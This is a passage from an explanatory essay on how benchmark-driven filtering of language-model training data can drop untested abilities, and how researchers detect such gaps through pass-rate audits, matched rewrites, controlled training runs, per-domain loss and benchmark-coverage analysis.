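Filtering data to suit benchmarks can also improve abilities that the benchmarks don't test. In Nemotron-CC, targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on all five groups of untargeted tasks above those of the unfiltered model. The models still did worse on these tasks than models trained on a broader selection, so narrow targeting can give up a possible improvement without causing a decline. An ability ends up below its unfiltered level only if it relies on text that the tested abilities don't need, the filter removes enough of that text, and later training doesn't make up for the loss.

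#### Reliance on different text

The single-benchmark experiments give direct evidence that some abilities need different text from others, because only the selection changed while the model size, training method and number of tokens stayed the same. The choice of text affected some abilities much more than others. Across the ten selections, TriviaQA scores ranged from 15.6 to 48.8, while scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, ranged only from 64.7 to 72.2. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. If so, factual knowledge is also the ability most likely to suffer from a poorly chosen filter.

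Models trained on different text can also end up with similar abilities. The DCLM-Baseline classifier and the selection for the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% of the pages they kept from DCLM-RefinedWeb, yet the resulting models had almost the same scores on both groups of tests. The two targeted selections shared more, 47%, but produced models with different strengths. A filter may therefore discard many of the pages another filter keeps without making the model less capable.

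#### Removal of the needed text

The evidence that filters remove the needed text is less direct. The halved TriviaQA score implies that the data selected for PIQA lacked much of what quiz questions require, but Mizrahi and colleagues didn't identify the missing pages or put them back. Models can also learn from short passages like those Rathi and Radford found scattered through other documents, so a filter rarely removes everything relevant to an ability, and a partial loss is more likely than a complete one.

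All these results come from benchmarks that the researchers deliberately left out of the selection. They can't show what happens to an ability that neither these benchmarks nor the ones used for selection measure, such as judging when to ask for missing information. Such an ability might depend on conversations or workplace messages, which may differ from exam questions more than exam questions differ from each other.

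#### Repair by later training

No experiment here directly tests whether later training restores the capabilities a model loses when its data filter is chosen using benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues didn't check whether the differences between their models remained after later training.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The models then ranked in much the same order on every benchmark, whereas direct testing had often produced conflicting orders. This is indirect evidence that some gaps in particular skills may reflect a lack of practice that a developer can make up later. But a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model has recovered everything it lost to filtering, and the experiment didn't compare models that differed only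 in how their training data was filtered.

Practice also requires examples. Developers can supply them for a skill that has a benchmark, as in this experiment. But if they use the same benchmarks to decide what later training should cover, they can leave out an untested skill again. General training may not make up for missing knowledge, since it didn't restore the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out.

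## How omissions are detected

Researchers can look for a gap in a training set by checking the text or by testing the finished models. Checking the text takes few resources and can show that a filter removes more of one kind of writing than of another, and sometimes why. Showing that a capability is missing as a result requires comparing trained models.

### Pass-rate audits

The simplest method is to label documents by group, run the filter, and compare the share of each group that passes. If a group makes up a share *g* of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction *r*_g of its documents and *r*_o of all others, the group's share of the filtered set is

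*g* *r*_g / (*g* *r*_g + (1 − *g*) *r*_o).

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the pool, and the filter keeps 5% of its documents and 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 documents, the filter keeps 5 of the group's 100 and 135 of the other 900. The group's share falls from 10% to 3.6% (5 of 140 documents).

These rates don't yet establish systematic exclusion, because the group's documents may be worse on average. The table shows two situations that produce the same pass rates, assuming the filter rejects every unsound document.

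| Situation | Sound documents, group | Sound documents, others | Sound ones kept, group | Sound ones kept, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal quality | 20% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal quality | 60% | 60% | 8.3% | 25% |

Every sound document has the same chance of passing in the first situation, but in the second, a sound document from the group is only a third as likely to pass as one from elsewhere. To tell the two situations apart, auditors must either have people judge the documents without seeing the filter's score or start with text already known to be good. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a check of the latter kind, in which developers ran common web filters on technical text they had selected. Such a check can show that a filter rejects good text, but comparing groups also requires equally good text from each.

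The group labels can be wrong too, since they usually come from a classifier and are themselves a proxy. Suppose only 30% of the documents labelled as a dialect are really in it, and the rest are lists of search terms. If the filter keeps 15% of the real dialect documents, the same as for other text, and 1% of the lists, the pass rate for the labelled group is

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 1% = 5.2%.

The audit would show a large gap even though the filter treats the dialect fairly. Native speakers found labels this poor when they checked C4 text labeled as African American Language.

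An overall pass rate also doesn't show which step of a pipeline causes a loss. The rates of successive steps multiply, so overall rates of 5% for the group and 15% for the rest could come from a language filter that passes 50% and 75%, followed by a quality classifier that keeps 10% and 20% of what reaches it. To find where the loss occurs, developers need a record of what each step rejected. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), which describes models for search, used a collection of about 1.4 billion English query-document pairs that makes this possible. The developers kept weak pairs in the collection, attached a quality flag, a duplicate marker and a relevance score to every pair, and applied the filter only when training began. Anyone with the data can therefore change the thresholds or count the pairs they exclude. But more than half of the collection comes from FineWeb-Edu, and the new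 labels can't restore pages that FineWeb-Edu's own classifier had already removed.

The pool also has gaps. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched. An audit that starts from the pool doesn't count such a page as either kept or rejected.

### Matched rewrites

Researchers can also rescore a document after changing only its style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with their Wikipedia-style rewrites. This rules out topic and facts as causes of a difference in score.

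The same test would work for dialect if speakers wrote each repair guide twice, once in the dialect and once in the standard language. Suppose they write 100 pairs with these results:

| | Standard version passes | Standard version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version passes | 40 | 5 |
| Dialect version fails | 30 | 25 |

The filter keeps 70 of the standard versions and 45 of the dialect versions. The evidence for an effect comes from the 35 pairs in which only one version passed. The standard version passed in 30 of these pairs and the dialect version in 5. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 trials.

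Rewriting can change more than the style, for example by making a text longer or correcting its spelling. To detect this, the same writer or model rewrites the guide a second time but keeps it in the original dialect. Any rise in this third version's score must come from changes other than dialect. Someone also has to check that the facts are still the same.

Scoring pairs of texts that differ only in dialect can show that dialect lowers the filter's score. The pairs may not resemble what people post online, so the test doesn't measure how much real web text the filter rejects because of dialect. It also doesn't establish whether a model would have learned anything useful from the rejected versions.

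### Training comparisons

Training one model on filtered text and another on the unfiltered pool tests how filtering affects capabilities, but the two sets often differ in size as well as content. In the smallest experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the RefinedWeb filter kept about 87 million of 670 million tokens. Their larger models eventually did better on the pool than on the filtered text, but the pool gave them almost eight times as much distinct text. The comparison suited their question, which was whether to filter at all. It doesn't show that the rejected pages contained anything special, because more text of the kind that passed might have helped just as much.

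A third model, trained on a random 87 million tokens from the pool, would separate the two effects:

loss(pool) − loss(filtered) = [loss(pool) − loss(random)] + [loss(random) − loss(filtered)].

The first bracket is the effect of having more text, and the second is the effect of selecting that text with the filter. If text is so plentiful that no model trains on the same page twice, a random sample of the pool can serve as the unfiltered set, and the comparison needs only two models.

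Each of the other controls removes a different explanation for a result.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same model size and number of training tokens | One model had more capacity or longer training |
| Random sample as large as the filtered set | The filtered set did worse only because it was smaller |
| Several runs with different random seeds | The difference was luck |
| Removal of test text from every training set | One model had memorised the test |
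| Tests that nobody used to tune the filter | The developers had fitted the filter to the test |
| Several model sizes | The effect exists only in small models |

The last control matters because results from small models can be wrong for large ones, as the raw-pool result from Mohri and colleagues' smallest model was. Testing every kind of text at full scale is too expensive, so developers have to extrapolate from a few model sizes.

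Tests that played no part in tuning can still miss an ability if no one has written a test for it.

### Loss by domain

Measuring loss requires only samples of text, so researchers can apply it to far more kinds of writing than question-and-answer benchmarks cover. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) divides text from 16 sources into 546 domains of English and program code. These include 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages, tweets classified as African American Language, and many academic fields. The aim was at least 100,000 tokens per domain.

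Researchers trained six models with one billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each. Three used only Common Crawl text (C4, mC4 or RefinedWeb). The other three used the Pile, RedPajama or Dolma, which add sources such as academic papers and code. All six had the same vocabulary and training settings. The researchers also removed any training document that shared a paragraph with the test text, except where the test text was code.

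The three Common Crawl models did extremely badly in a few domains. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on papers from arXiv, a site for scientific preprints. Guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000, so on average the model gave the correct token a lower probability than random guessing would. The RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 21,652 on code in Max, a programming language for music.

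Yet the C4 model had a perplexity of only 14 on another collection of academic papers. The arXiv collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code many scientists use to write formulas, so the model's training data probably lacked LaTeX more than it lacked academic knowledge. C4's rule against pages with curly brackets is a likely cause, since LaTeX uses them constantly. Magnusson and colleagues say only that filtering may have completely removed some types of language. The experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the three better models were also trained on sources that the Common Crawl models didn't have.

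The way researchers average the domains can hide or exaggerate such a gap. RedPajama's test text has seven domains of roughly equal size. If a model has a perplexity of 391,171 on one and 15 on each of the other six, averaging the losses and converting the result gives a perplexity of about 64, which looks poor but not alarming. Averaging the seven perplexities gives about 55,900, which barely reflects the other six domains. Listing each domain separately avoids both problems, but if each of 546 domains has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 27 will look bad by chance. Researchers therefore need a second training run to check a suspicious domain.

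Comparing one model's perplexity across two domains can also be misleading. Magnusson and colleagues found higher perplexity on short posts from Gab, a social network, than on long 4chan threads, largely because a long thread gives the model more context. Comparing two models on the same domain avoids this problem.

A lower loss may not mean a more useful ability. In a preliminary analysis, loss on some sources fell as scores on certain tasks rose, but loss on other sources rose with the scores. Common words also dominate the total loss. In one 7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the loss on a set of web domains. A model could therefore fail on a dialect's distinctive words while its loss on the dialect as a whole barely changed, and researchers would miss the failure unless they measured those words separately.

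### Unnamed categories

All these methods require someone to name a group or domain before testing it. One way to find others is to read rejected documents at random. If a kind of text makes up a share ε of the rejected documents, a reader who samples *n* of them will see at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A reader must sample about 3,000 documents at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of a kind that makes up one in 1,000. The reader must also recognise it as worth keeping, which may require knowing the dialect or the trade. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that researchers in other fields supply collections of text that AI developers wouldn't think of. A specialist in rural housing, for example, could contribute repair guides without knowing how a language model works.

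### Gaps in benchmarks

The nearest equivalent of a pass-rate audit for a benchmark is to divide the ability it is supposed to test into parts, assign each question to a part, and look for parts with no questions. The following example is an invented benchmark of 200 questions that is supposed to test advice on home repairs.

| Task | Full description in standard English | Essential fact missing | Full description in dialect |
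|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Explain the repair | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise when to call a professional | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A high total score is no evidence of ability in the four empty cells and little evidence in the nearly empty ones. If a model answers all four dialect questions correctly, its true success rate on such questions could still be as low as 47%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The table also depends on which categories its author thinks to include. If the author doesn't think of dialect, the table will have no column for it and won't show the gap.

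Psychologists call this kind of coverage content validity. It is part of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. 29 experts read the articles. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured. About 12% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% used some such data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity.

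Reusing convenient data can leave some kinds of task untested without anyone noticing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them won't test how well models handle larger numbers. In their checklist, they ask benchmark makers to state which aspects of an ability they have excluded, and to sample items from the whole range of possible tasks.

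The percentages are approximate because most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that received two reviews was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies published without peer review. It assessed what the articles reported, so a benchmark with a clear definition and a stated rationale could still have few items that test half of that definition.

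In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. The 14 design criteria include defining the ability, explaining how the tasks represent it, involving experts and describing how people should use the score. None of them is about whether the items cover the whole ability. A bookkeeping benchmark could therefore get full marks for design even if none of its tasks required asking a question, although a separate documentation criterion covers whether its makers discuss limitations. The researchers left out criteria that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to judge, which may explain why they didn't score coverage.

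Researchers need access to the items to fill in a table like the one above. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that overall scores can't show what a benchmark covers, and that developers should publish every item together with each model's answer. They have started a public collection called OpenEval. With such data, researchers could also apply a standard check from educational testing, which flags items whose results agree poorly with the rest of the test.

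An item may agree poorly with the others because its answer key is wrong, or because it tests a rare skill, such as one of four dialect questions among 200. Automatically deleting every item flagged for poor agreement could remove all the questions that cover a neglected skill, so someone should read the flagged items first.

### Leaderboards as slices

Agreement between whole benchmarks gives another kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of mathematical reasoning, for instance, should give partly similar results if they measure the same thing, and their correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities. Comparing benchmarks this way can expose one whose name misdescribes what it measures, but it can't reveal an ability that no benchmark measures.

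Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to estimate how much is missing. He treats each benchmark as a flat slice of a many-dimensional object and asks how much of the object the slices leave undetermined. He first calculates the effective dimensionality of a set of *k* benchmarks,

*d* = *k*² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between scores and show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For two benchmarks with correlation ρ, this is 2 / (1 + ρ²), which is 2 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

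For 12 common benchmarks, Wang obtains an effective dimensionality of 2.11 across 295 models and 4.80 across the better half of them, so the value depends on which models are compared. It also isn't a count of the skills tested. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and the other subjects in MMLU, which would give an effective dimensionality of 1.04, although physics and history questions cover different knowledge. A low value may mean only that developers train their models on similar text.

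Wang then derives an upper bound on how much two models with the same scores could differ. The bound assumes that scores depend almost linearly on abilities. He supports this assumption by showing that linear formulas reproduce most of each benchmark's results, but the inputs to these formulas come from the same set of scores, so the formulas can't show how scores relate to abilities that nobody has measured.

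The bound also treats each model as a convex shape in the space of abilities. If a model were a single point and the scores were exactly linear, *d* independent benchmarks would determine its position in *d* dimensions. The benchmarks would then miss differences only in the remaining dimensions, where the theorem gives just the trivial limit that two objects inside a ball of radius *R* can be at most 2*R* apart.

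The published distances exceed even that limit.

| Leaderboard | Distance calculated by Wang | Greatest possible distance, 2*R* |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM v2, 6 benchmarks | 21.2 | 10.1 |
| Extended set, 12 benchmarks | 27.6 | 14.6 |
| LiveBench, 7 benchmarks | 16.1 | 8.6 |

An upper bound larger than the greatest possible distance is true but uninformative. The calculation also appears to contain an error, because it uses an angle that by definition can't exceed 90 degrees (1.57 radians), yet the three values given are between 1.88 and 2.10. The claim that the blind spot is 26 to 385 times as large as the leading model's advantage depends on these distances, so it is unsupported.

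Wang also estimates a 38% to 49% chance that the two leading models would swap places if the ranking covered all abilities. He assumes that unmeasured abilities are independent of measured ones, which is doubtful because he reports an average correlation of 0.75 between rankings from benchmarks, human votes and automated judges. However, many other assumptions could also give a figure near 50% for two models that are almost tied.

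His most useful result comes from splitting the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two groups had different top models. First place among closely matched models therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks a leaderboard includes. The experiment doesn't show which abilities all 12 benchmarks leave out.

### Closed training sets

Most companies that sell language models don't publish their training text or the pages they rejected. Outsiders can run publicly available filters on labelled documents, but they can't know whether a company uses the same filters or thresholds. If a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can also measure the model's loss on many domains, but without a matching model trained on unfiltered text, they can't tell whether a high loss comes from a filter, a missing source or some other part of training.

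The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers the main datasets, the types of content and the web domains the provider scraped most. It also covers, in general terms, how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

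The last of these can reveal that a provider used a list of blocked words or a classifier against illegal material. The template doesn't require providers to describe their quality filters, give thresholds, or report the share of each language or group that passed. If a summary names a public dataset such as FineWeb-Edu, readers can look up how its developers filtered it. If it names only a crawler and a list of domains, readers can't calculate any pass rates, because they don't know how many pages the provider collected from each site or how many it kept.
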